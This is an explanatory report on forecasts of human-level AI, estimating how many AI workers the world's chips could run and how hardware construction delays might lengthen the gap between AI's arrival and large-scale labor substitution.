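# Adding Hardware Construction Delays to Forecasts of Human-Level AI

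## What a training-compute threshold forecasts, and what it leaves out

Human-level AI can do people's work about as well as they can. Forecasters need something measurable to stand in for it, and since 2020 they have often used computing power. They estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, project the growth of the largest training runs, and find the year in which those runs become large enough. That year is their forecast for the first human-level system. Taking over whole occupations would require running many copies of the system at once, and those copies need chips, electricity and buildings that take years to put in place. Researchers disagree about whether this would delay the replacement of human labor, and by how long.

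### Training and running a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a developer runs the network on a huge body of data and adjusts the parameters slightly after each step until the network performs well. The trained model is saved as a file. In inference, the engineers' term for running the model, someone loads the file onto chips and gives the model a task, such as answering a customer's question or writing a program.

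Both activities use computation, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A data center that sustains 10^19 FLOP/s needs 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

A model only has to be trained once, and its owner can then copy the resulting file for almost nothing. But each copy occupies chips for as long as it works. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, an article from a research group that studies trends in AI, gives typical figures of tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train a leading model and a few dozen to run one instance. A company that wants twice the output from the same model needs twice the runtime compute, which is the computation used to run a trained model.

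Developers can also trade training compute for runtime compute. Epoch AI models output as proportional to I × T^c, where I is runtime compute, T is training compute, and c is a constant around 1, though its value is substantially uncertain. If c is exactly 1, a model with a tenth of the training compute can match a fully trained one by using ten times the runtime compute, for instance to produce many answers and keep the best. The trade works only over a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but it makes the training threshold less fixed. A developer might reach human-level work early with a less trained model that uses more runtime compute, and in this example each AI worker would then need ten times as many chips. In this report, an AI worker is the amount of running AI that does the work of one full-time human in a given task.

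### The Bio Anchors forecast

The best-known threshold forecast is the "Bio Anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the report treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Its three factors are the computation required, how fast better algorithms reduce that requirement, and the growth of the largest training run.

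The requirement is the training-compute threshold, the amount of computation that the forecaster assumes to be enough to train an AI of the stated capability. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculates it for neural networks with the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", roughly the thinking a person does in one second. Cotra puts it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times the central estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. K and α are constants, fitted to experience with existing networks, used to calculate from P how many pieces of feedback the model needs in order to learn. H is the "horizon length", the subjective time the model must work to get each piece of feedback.

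Cotra named H as the largest source of uncertainty. A model that handles customer service calls might learn from feedback every few seconds or minutes, while a model with abilities that natural selection shaped over generations might need subjective years for each piece of feedback. Depending on H, the median requirement ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra added three more anchors, based on the computation in one human lifetime, the size of the genome and the course of evolution. Cotra then weighted each hypothesis and kept some probability that no amount of computation would be enough.

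In Cotra's model, the other two factors are algorithmic progress, which steadily lowers the requirement, and the largest affordable training run, which grows as chips become cheaper and companies spend more. The probability of arrival by a given year is the probability that the requirement for that year is below the largest run anyone would pay for. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) lists Bio Anchors dates of 2043 for a requirement of about 10^33 FLOP, 2050 for 10^36 and 2062 for 10^39. The requirement is the most speculative number in the forecast, and a thousandfold error in it moves the date by roughly a decade.

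The error that mattered in practice was underestimating the growth of effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) compares the forecast with data that Epoch AI gathered for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute for training to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, whose efficiency tripled each year instead of rising by about 30% as forecast. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the expected pace and about 12 at the observed pace. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's version of the model gives 2030.

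This correction also matters for hardware. Better algorithms bring the threshold closer without adding chips to the world's stock, and the world will have fewer chips in 2030 than in 2050. An earlier arrival therefore means a greater shortage of chips, unless the same advances also reduce the computation needed to run each copy.

With old or new numbers, the method forecasts the date when an AI that can do the work first exists. Cotra's forecast was for "transformative AI", which Cotra defined in the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence* as AI systems capable of a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, to 20 or 30% a year. Cotra described the forecast as one of when developers would have systems with that capability. One copy of such a system could not make the world economy grow by 20%. The definition assumes that many copies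 are running, and the crossing of the two lines does not indicate when that will be the case. Cotra's formula includes the compute needed to run a human-level model, 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, but uses it only as a step towards estimating the compute needed for training.

### Performing a task and automating it

Davidson's definitions include the missing condition. In part 1 of Davidson's full study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, an AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations would profit from making the engineering and workflow changes it needs, and could finish them within a year if they made this a priority. The share of tasks that AI can perform is weighted by how much people earned doing each task in 2020. Only cognitive tasks count, including the mental part of manual jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak.

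AI can "readily automate" a share of tasks only if there is also enough runtime compute to replace all the people who do them. Davidson gives the example of an AI that can perform 50% of cognitive tasks in a world with only enough runtime compute to run one copy of it, which would automate almost none of that work.

The *Takeoff speeds report* measures replacement by how much AI produces. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to write more than a billion comparable ones to replace them at that task. The amount required can rise as other tasks are automated. If automating email moves people into programming, AI needs more copies to replace the programmers than it would have needed before.

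Davidson considered price a smaller obstacle. An A100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia, rented for about $1 an hour and delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s. Ten of them would match a standard median estimate of the human brain's computing power for about $10 an hour, so Davidson expected AI to be cheaper than a human at any task it could do. According to a footnote, though, demand could drive chip prices back up once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy, by an amount that depends on how quickly production can expand. On that reasoning, the number of AIs that can run is limited more by the supply of chips than by the cost of each copy.

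Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* reserves the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) for AI that could do any cognitive task, and uses "100%-AI" when there is also enough runtime compute to do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's otherwise careful summary of Davidson's work explained "can automate" as being theoretically smart enough to automate, which omits the requirement for enough compute to run the necessary copies. It is easy to make the same mistake when comparing the two headline forecasts. Davidson's run of Bio Anchors gave a median of 2053, while the Full Takeoff Model, which simulates the hardware for running AI as well as the size of training runs, gave 2043. The 2043 figure is the median year in which AI could readily *automate* all cognitive tasks, which Davidson notes is a higher bar than the one in Bio Anchors.

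AI could meet even the "readily automate" standard before any employer has used it to replace a worker. Davidson lists the lag between developing and deploying AI among the things the model leaves out.

### The gap in one occupation

Suppose a million people in some country work as insurance claims assessors, and on 1 January 2030 a company finishes training an AI that can do the whole job. This date is the arrival date for the occupation. Replacing all the assessors would take a million AI workers, but the chips available for this work can run only 125,000. The shortfall factor, which is the number of AI workers needed divided by the number that can run on the arrival date, is therefore 8.

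If the available hardware doubles every year, it reaches the required level after three doublings, on 1 January 2033. This is the capacity date, when there is enough hardware to run as many AI workers as large-scale labor substitution requires. The deployment gap is the time between the arrival date and large-scale labor substitution. It lasts three years if the insurers have rebuilt their procedures and satisfied their regulators by the capacity date. If they need until 2035, the gap is five years, and hardware is no longer the obstacle for the last two. With enough chips for two million AI workers in 2030, the shortfall factor would be one half, and the gap would depend only on the insurers' pace.

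Real cases are harder because an AI that can assess claims can probably do some accounting and legal work too. A chip running an assessor cannot run an accountant at the same time, so the number of AI workers needed has to cover every occupation that would use them.

The yearly doubling in the example is also only an assumption. A growth ceiling is a limit that a modeler sets on how fast hardware spending, or the hardware's output, can rise each year. It reflects lead times, the periods between deciding to build or order something and putting it to productive use. A buyer can often shorten the wait by paying more. Economists call these extra costs adjustment costs, and they rise more than proportionally the faster a capital stock expands.

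### Where AI stands, and four views of the gap

The leading AI systems of late 2026 carry out many kinds of office and software work on their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, analyzes scientific data, and installs and tests software. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 top Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. But the November 2026 entries in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* report that when Epoch AI gave these two models and four others real tasks from its own work, none yet met its standard for an employee. Epoch AI also found that the hardware capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

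There are four views about what happens after the first human-level AI arrives. Some forecasters think the arrival date is what matters, because even a modest number of human-level AIs doing AI research would change everything that follows. Others expect ample hardware from the start, since a developer with enough chips to train such an AI can run a very large number of copies on them. A third group thinks the lead times for chip plants, power equipment and data centers are long enough to delay the replacement of human labor by years. A fourth group accepts these lead times but expects investors to see the AI coming, order capacity before the AI that would fully use it exists (anticipatory investment), and pay extra for speed.

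## How many AI workers a given stock of chips can run

Calculating a shortfall factor requires knowing how many AI workers the world could run on the arrival date. A threshold forecast provides most of the information needed to estimate this. Dividing the size of the decisive training run by its duration gives the speed at which its chips were computing, and the same chips can run the finished model.

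### From a training run to a number of workers

Suppose the run takes C FLOP and lasts T seconds. Its chips then sustain C/T FLOP/s. If those chips are a share f of the world's AI compute, the world as a whole has C/(fT) FLOP/s. Only part of this can run AI workers, because developers keep some chips for experiments and for training the next model. Let s be the share available for running AI, and r the FLOP/s that one AI worker uses. The number of AI workers is

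N = sC / (fTr)

In the simplest case, all the world's chips are used for the training run and then for running the model, so s and f are both 1. If the run lasts 10^7 seconds and r is 10^16 FLOP/s, Cotra's figure for a human-level model, a threshold of 10^36 FLOP gives 10^36 / (10^7 × 10^16) = 10^13, or ten trillion AI workers. Davidson gets about ten trillion from the same threshold and r, both for 2020 algorithms, "with some other assumptions". Only the ratio s/f enters the formula, so the match doesn't depend on using every chip for training. Davidson expects the largest run to use about 10% of the world's AI compute a few years after investors recognize AI's value. If 10% of the chips then ran AI workers, the answer would still be ten trillion.

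A threshold of 10^28 FLOP, with everything else unchanged, gives 100,000 workers. That would be a large research staff, since Davidson puts the number of people improving the algorithms of leading AI systems in the tens of thousands. Davidson also warns that with a threshold below 10^28 FLOP, there may be too few AIs to speed up this research much. In the labor market as a whole, 100,000 workers would make little difference. If large-scale substitution needs a billion AI workers, the shortfall factor is 10,000 at a threshold of 10^28 FLOP, 1 at 10^32, and one ten-thousandth at 10^36.

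If training is viewed as experience, a run of 10^28 FLOP at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second gives the model 10^12 seconds of experience, or about 32,000 years. Finishing the run in 10^7 seconds requires processing 100,000 seconds of experience every second, which takes as much hardware as running 100,000 copies in real time. A model that learns from less experience needs fewer training chips, and those chips can run fewer copies.

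So a lower threshold means fewer workers at arrival if r stays the same, as it largely does in Cotra's framework. There, the low and high requirements differ mainly in horizon length, which affects training compute but not the size of the finished model. But the threshold could also be low because a smaller network is enough, and then r falls too. Suppose training compute grows with the square of network size, as it roughly does when developers split extra compute evenly between a larger network and more data. Lowering the threshold from 10^36 to 10^28 FLOP then shrinks the network, and with it r, by a factor of 10^4, so the chips can run a billion workers instead of 100,000.

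Better algorithms raise the same issue. In Davidson's model, software that doubles the efficiency of training also doubles the number of AIs that a chip can run. The threshold in physical FLOP and r therefore fall by the same factor, and N at arrival does not change. If training became a thousand times more efficient but running the model became only ten times more efficient, N at arrival would be a hundredth as large.

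The simplest case also leaves out most of the world's chips. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the largest run's share of the world's AI compute could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and that in 2030 it would still have room to grow by a factor of 10 to 100. This implies that f will be 10% or less in 2030. If f is 1% and half of all chips run AI, a threshold of 10^28 FLOP gives five million workers.

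People disagree about whether the developer could get those other chips. A company whose AI can do any remote job could pay more to rent a chip than almost any other customer, and it could spend its earnings on renting more. But rivals own many of the chips, cloud providers have contracts with existing customers, and a government might ban running the model outside a few secure sites. A developer confined to its training cluster would have C/(Tr) workers, which is 100,000 in the low case.

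### Counting from the chips in service

The formula considers only the FLOP/s that chips provide, but running a language model also requires moving a lot of data. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates how much output real chips can deliver, measured in tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and write, and they average about three quarters of an English word.

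Epoch AI considered all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which numbered 3.4 million and had roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumed that they all ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. The chips sit in racks of 72. Each request has 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input and asks for 1,000 tokens of output, and every user must receive at least 35 tokens a second.

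A model handles a request in two stages, prefill and decoding. During prefill, it reads the whole input at once and stores intermediate results for every token in the chips' memory. During decoding, it writes the output one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, and the stored results for every conversation in progress. Epoch AI assumed that each stage takes as long as its arithmetic or its data transfer, whichever is slower.

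For B simultaneous users with short requests, prefill needs about B milliseconds of arithmetic. Decoding 1,000 tokens for each user needs 868 + 0.5B milliseconds of data transfer. All users share the 868 milliseconds spent fetching the parameters, so the rack spends less time per token as users are added. Operators can also overlap the two stages, doing the arithmetic for one batch while moving data for another. The time per batch is then the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds. Up to about 870 users, each added user increases the number of tokens the rack produces per second. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are fully busy and extra users slow everyone down without increasing output. With 25,000 tokens of input, the limit falls to about 130 users.

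Epoch AI then accounted for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. This raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. In theory, a GB200 rack could generate more than 600,000 tokens a second.

Real systems are slower. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same architecture, from a public collection of experiments called InferenceX. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and lost another 5 milliseconds at each step. These corrections reduced the estimated output of a rack to 400,000 tokens a second. Applying them to a full rack is still an extrapolation, because the largest experiments used far fewer chips.

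In the study, all the chips together produce 20 billion output tokens a second with the shortest requests, 6 billion with medium requests and 500 million with the longest. The chips and the model are the same in each case, so the fortyfold difference comes entirely from the amount of text the model has to keep in context.

The study's figures also give a rough value for f. Multiplying the number of racks by their rated speed gives about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s for the low-precision arithmetic that chips use to run models. The largest training run on Epoch AI's public list in mid-2026 was that of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s if it lasted 10^7 seconds. Training uses more precise arithmetic and never reaches the rated speed. Even if the chips ran at only a tenth of that speed, the run would have needed little more than 1% of them, and these chips are less than half of the world's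 stock. Larger undisclosed runs would raise this figure.

Epoch AI expected the capacity to serve a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. More recently, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the computing power of the whole stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that growth in the stock will slow towards that rate unless sales growth picks up again.

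Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The agent figure is based on an index that Epoch AI introduced because FLOP/s alone is a poor guide to inference. The index also accounts for memory and communication between chips, as Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Applying N = sC/(fTr) to successive generations of chips with a constant r would therefore have missed almost half of the year's growth.

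Demand seems to be growing even faster. The number of tokens that Google processes has risen about tenfold in a year, and so has an estimate for all providers together. In its May study, Epoch AI also looked at software engineers, who use AI most intensively. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per employee per working day, assuming 25 input tokens for every output token. Some engineers at Apple are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens. If every engineer in the world who uses AI daily used it at Meta's or Apple's rate, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could supply 4 billion if requests were of medium length, but not if they were the longest. Epoch AI acknowledges that these proxies are weak. The totals mix input with output and small models with large ones, and providers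 changed their prices during the period.

### From streams to workers

A stream is a single conversation running at 35 tokens a second, a speed that users find acceptable. Dividing the chips' total output by this speed gives the number of streams they can run in parallel, which is about 570 million with short requests, 170 million with medium ones and 14 million with the longest. How much of a job a stream can do depends on how many tokens the job takes, how often the AI fails and has to start again, and how long it waits for a program to finish or a colleague to answer. A stream can also work through the night, writing about 3 million tokens in 24 hours.

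Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts tokens into working days in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second uses software tasks that the evaluation group METR had timed with human programmers. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which implies between 800,000 and 8 million for a full working day. These rates give the following numbers of AI workers for the chips in the May study.

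| Input per request | Parallel streams | Workers at 240,000 tokens a day | Workers at 800,000 tokens a day | Workers at 8 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 570 million | 7.2 billion | 2.2 billion | 220 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 170 million | 2.2 billion | 650 million | 65 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 14 million | 180 million | 54 million | 5 million |

The same chips could run anywhere from 5 million to 7 billion AI workers. The column based on the speed of thought is probably too generous. At Meta, AI already writes about four times as many tokens per employee as the employee thinks in a day, yet Meta still employs these people. The top row doesn't suit long jobs, since a typical request from a coding agent has around 25,000 tokens of input and a long session can have several hundred thousand. Excluding that row and column, the range is 5 million to 650 million.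 This range still assumes that the chips do nothing else, and it counts workers only for tasks that a model like Kimi K2.6 can do.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone could run about 7 million "digital workers" in the autumn of 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. (The economic model *GATE* (2025) uses the same term for its unit of AI labor.) The calculation started from the roughly 480,000 H100 equivalents, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, that OpenAI was thought to use for running models. Together they could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens. A separate estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages gave 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and applied both conversion rates.

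The same hardware could run only about 100,000 workers if each needed the computing power of a human brain, which Epoch AI takes to be 10^15 FLOP/s. Running seven million workers on 10^25 FLOP a day implies an r of less than 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about 1/60 of the brain figure and 1/600 of Cotra's figure of 10^16. This suggests that Cotra's figure is much too high for the work that current models can do. It is weaker evidence about an AI that could do a whole job, because nobody has run one yet and the tasks that models cannot do today may be the ones that need the most computation.

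Estimates for future systems depend just as heavily on r. Take a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP over 100 days, 400 times the size of Grok 4's. The cluster sustains 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, and if all of this went into running the model, it could support these numbers of workers:

| What one worker needs | r in FLOP/s | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figure for a human-level model | 10^16 | 2.3 million |
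| A central estimate for the human brain | 10^15 | 23 million |
| 10 tokens a second from a model the size of GPT-5 | 3 × 10^12 | 8 billion |
| 10 tokens a second from a model 20 times larger | 6 × 10^13 | 390 million |
| 1,000 tokens a second from a model 20 times larger | 6 × 10^15 | 4 million |

The third row uses the middle of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, which is 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Ten tokens a second is close to the speed of human thought. In the fourth row, the model is 20 times larger (the square root of 400), following the even split between network size and data. In the last row, the AI must write a hundred times as much as a person thinks to reach human quality, because it checks its work, goes down wrong paths and tries again. Two forecasters who agree on the date, the training run and the number of chips can still differ by a factor of 2,000 on the number of workers.

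Better measurements of agents would narrow this range. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, has developed a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents to measure how many agents a system can run at once, per megawatt, without falling below set speeds. The recorded sessions replace the assumptions about request length. Converting the number of agents into a number of workers would still require knowing how much each agent accomplishes in a day.

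### Why the compute per worker changes

Halving r has the same effect on N as doubling the world's stock of chips, and it requires no construction. When engineers find a more efficient way to run a model, or train a smaller one that does the same work, operators can load the new software onto every suitable chip already in a data center. Gains from better chips are limited by how fast factories can make the chips.

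There are no good public measurements of r itself, so researchers track the price of reaching a fixed score on a test. Epoch AI found in 2025 that this price had been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the test. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a larger set of prices and found a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The latest estimate, from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), is 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats an example from that work. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science exam. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6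 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question.

Prices can fall without a fall in r. Cheaper chips and competition that cuts providers' profits both lower prices, but neither lets an installed chip run more workers. Cheaper hardware can't explain most of the decline, though. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the price of AI performance is falling six times faster than the price of computing. Software must account for a large part of the decline that hardware doesn't explain, but the studies' headline rates are better read as an upper limit on how fast r is falling.

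The rates also apply to abilities that some model already had at the start of the period. The cost of reaching an old score falls because small models catch up with the previous year's large ones. The first AI that can do a whole job will be at the start of this process, when it is still expensive to run. The value of r that determines the shortfall factor on the arrival date is therefore high, and the rapid decline begins afterwards, when it can shorten the deployment gap.

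Other changes raise r. Models that reason at length before answering use more tokens per task, and agents that work for hours accumulate a long record of what they have done. In the May study, going from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens of input cut the number of streams by a factor of 40. The reduction is probably smaller for agents, because Epoch AI treated every request as new. An agent's requests mostly repeat the conversation so far, so the chips can reuse stored results. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, describes this reuse as extremely high. Reuse saves arithmetic but takes up memory. The stored results of many long conversations do not all fit in the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move some to slower storage and send each new request to the machine that holds the right ones.

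Even as agents spread in 2026, the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, according to data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, reported by Fortune (2026). Over roughly the last month of that period, the share of usage going to the most advanced models also dropped, from about 53% to 45%. Some of the saving therefore probably came from moving simpler work to cheaper models, which lowers the compute per task. But the average price per token doesn't account for how many tokens each task takes. If a company's agents write three times as many tokens per task, the company pays more per task even at a 41% lower price per token.

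Developers also raise r when they use runtime compute in place of training compute. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson gives an example where the threshold is 10^36 FLOP and the developer stops training at 10^34. The developer has enough chips to run 100 billion copies of the full model, and by using them to run the weaker model instead, it might get the output of a billion copies of the full one. Davidson thinks such substitution could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, perhaps more. Including it in the model brings the best-guess date forward by about five years.

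## The view that the date of first arrival is what matters

If the important work needs only a few AI workers, an estimate of their total number can be wrong by a factor of 2,000 without it mattering. Replacing human labor across the economy would take hundreds of millions of AI workers, but AI research employs few people. By Epoch AI's rough count, the companies developing the most advanced models had about 10,000 employees in total in 2025, and not all of them were researchers.

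Forecasts that stop at the arrival date rest on the idea that AI research could soon make up for a shortage of chips. The developer of the first human-level AI has a strong reason to use it on AI research before anything else, since the company sells AI and its rivals are trying to build better AI. Each time this research reduces the computation an AI worker needs, the company can run more workers to look for the next improvement. If the world had chips for only one in a thousand of the AI workers it could use on the arrival date, a year or two of such research might close much of that gap, or produce an AI that helps to build hardware faster. Someone who accepts this will care about when AI research becomes automated, and will treat the world's chip supply on that day as a detail.

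### How the AI Futures Model treats compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, makes forecasts of this kind. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a simulation of software research at one leading AI company. The simulation's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The last is superintelligence.

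The simulation divides the company's compute in fixed shares among training, experiments and running AI coders. The milestone definitions also limit runtime compute. An Automated Coder has to do its work on 5% of the company's compute, and a Superhuman AI Researcher gets another 1% for choosing and interpreting experiments. An AI that could write all the code but needed half the company's chips would not qualify. This condition is stricter than the one in Bio Anchors, but it covers only one company's chips.

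Hardware supply also affects the arrival date, because the company's compute may grow more slowly if chip production, investment or energy runs short. The group's previous model put a similar coding milestone about five years earlier. About one year of that difference comes from projecting slower growth in compute and staff, and about another year comes from counting the compute that experiments use.

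The definition of one other milestone, "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", includes deployment in the wider economy. This AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasters imagine dropping it into the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must then be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. Because there may not be enough compute to automate them all at once, it only has to manage any 10% of the jobs at a time, using half the country's AI compute.

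At that rate, doing 95% of the jobs at once would take up to 4.75 times all the AI compute in the country. An AI could therefore pass the test with a shortfall factor of almost 5 for remote jobs alone. If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, as Emberson estimated for recent years, closing that shortfall would take about 16 months. The shortfall on the arrival date would be smaller, because the test uses present-day chips and the stock will have grown by then.

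The model leaves out hardware production and the automation of the general economy. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted for this by hand, raising the probability of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because AI could speed up hardware production.

Later work has concentrated on the arrival date. The original model extrapolated METR's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing a single parameter, which sets how the horizon's growth speeds up, could move that model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It proposes an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33, which, like the original, stops at the automation of AI research.

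In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. This simple version does not include chips. The full model still includes the company's compute. It now also accounts for the training needed before a software improvement takes effect, which makes very fast progress less likely.

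### Counting the copies at one company

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how many copies of its AI the leading company would run in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which that fictional company automates its research during 2027. The company has 7 million H100 equivalents in the first quarter of 2027 and 15 million in the last, and uses 6% of them to run AI researchers.

Dean's calculation assumes a model with 10 trillion parameters and a specialized chip, still hypothetical in 2025, with 17.8 terabytes of memory. The parameters take up 5 terabytes, and another 11 are available for the stored results of conversations, which is enough for 440 copies per chip if each has 20,000 tokens in context. A thousand chips could then run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. Spreading the model over groups of ten chips, with ten copies per group, would give only 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second.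 Each copy would be 30 times faster, but total output would fall by a factor of about 15.

As a compromise, Dean settled on 300,000 copies in early 2027, each thinking about 20 times as fast as a person, and 600,000 faster copies by the end of the year. The chips running them would provide about 1% of the world's AI compute.

Actual hardware has stayed close to the early part of this forecast. Dean expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100 equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) a year later. If the total grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 0.9 million over the year. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of this hardware from cloud companies,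 so the argument depends on their keeping access to it.

These figures are enough for a rough count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines an H100 equivalent by its rated speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI, 10^25 FLOP a day from 480,000 of them, implies 12% of that speed in practice, or 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each. At that rate, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could deliver 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, enough for these numbers of AI workers:

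| What one worker needs | r in FLOP/s | On 1% of the chips | On 5% | On 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figure for a human-level model | 10^16 | 420 | 2,100 | 21,000 |
| A central estimate for the human brain | 10^15 | 4,200 | 21,000 | 210,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate from tokens | 1.65 × 10^13 | 250,000 | 1.3 million | 13 million |

The workers in the first two rows run day and night, so each covers three eight-hour shifts. The last row already accounts for this. Half of the chips is roughly the share OpenAI used for research and training in 2025, and the other half served its products.

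In two of the three rows, OpenAI could have run more AI workers on 5% of its chips than all the frontier companies have employees. Even with Cotra's figure, 2,100 copies would cover 6,300 shifts a day. The claim that one company has enough hardware to automate its research staff therefore holds over most of the range of r, as long as the first AI able to do the work needs no more computation than Cotra assumed.

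OpenAI's stock of compute is also growing quickly. The company expects its data centers to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* uses 12 gigawatts as an example, and at that level every number in the table would be at least six times as large. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI.

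It is much less clear that there would be enough agents for the economy as a whole. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that all the AI hardware produced worldwide over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models, and that construction could delay some of that hardware. Whether that is enough depends on what each agent can do and on hardware that is not yet in service.

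### Experiments compete for the same chips

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Dean keeps the share for running copies at 6% because a larger share would give the company plenty of research labor but too little compute for experiments. The share for experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% at the end of 2027, or about 5 million H100 equivalents. That is three times OpenAI's total stock at the end of 2025 and more than five times what the copies use. A company can thus have enough hardware to run its automated researchers long before it has enough for the research in Dean's scenario.

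In Dean's forecast, the share of the company's chips that serves customers falls from 33% in 2024 to 13% at the end of 2027, though the amount of hardware serving them grows from 75,000 H100 equivalents to 2 million. The company also delays releasing its best models because they are so useful for its own research. If developers behave this way, fewer chips will be available to run the most capable AI for other people just after it arrives than there would be otherwise, and the deployment gap will be longer.

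The AI Futures Model combines labor and compute in a formula for the rate at which the company gets through experiments:

X = (α·C^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

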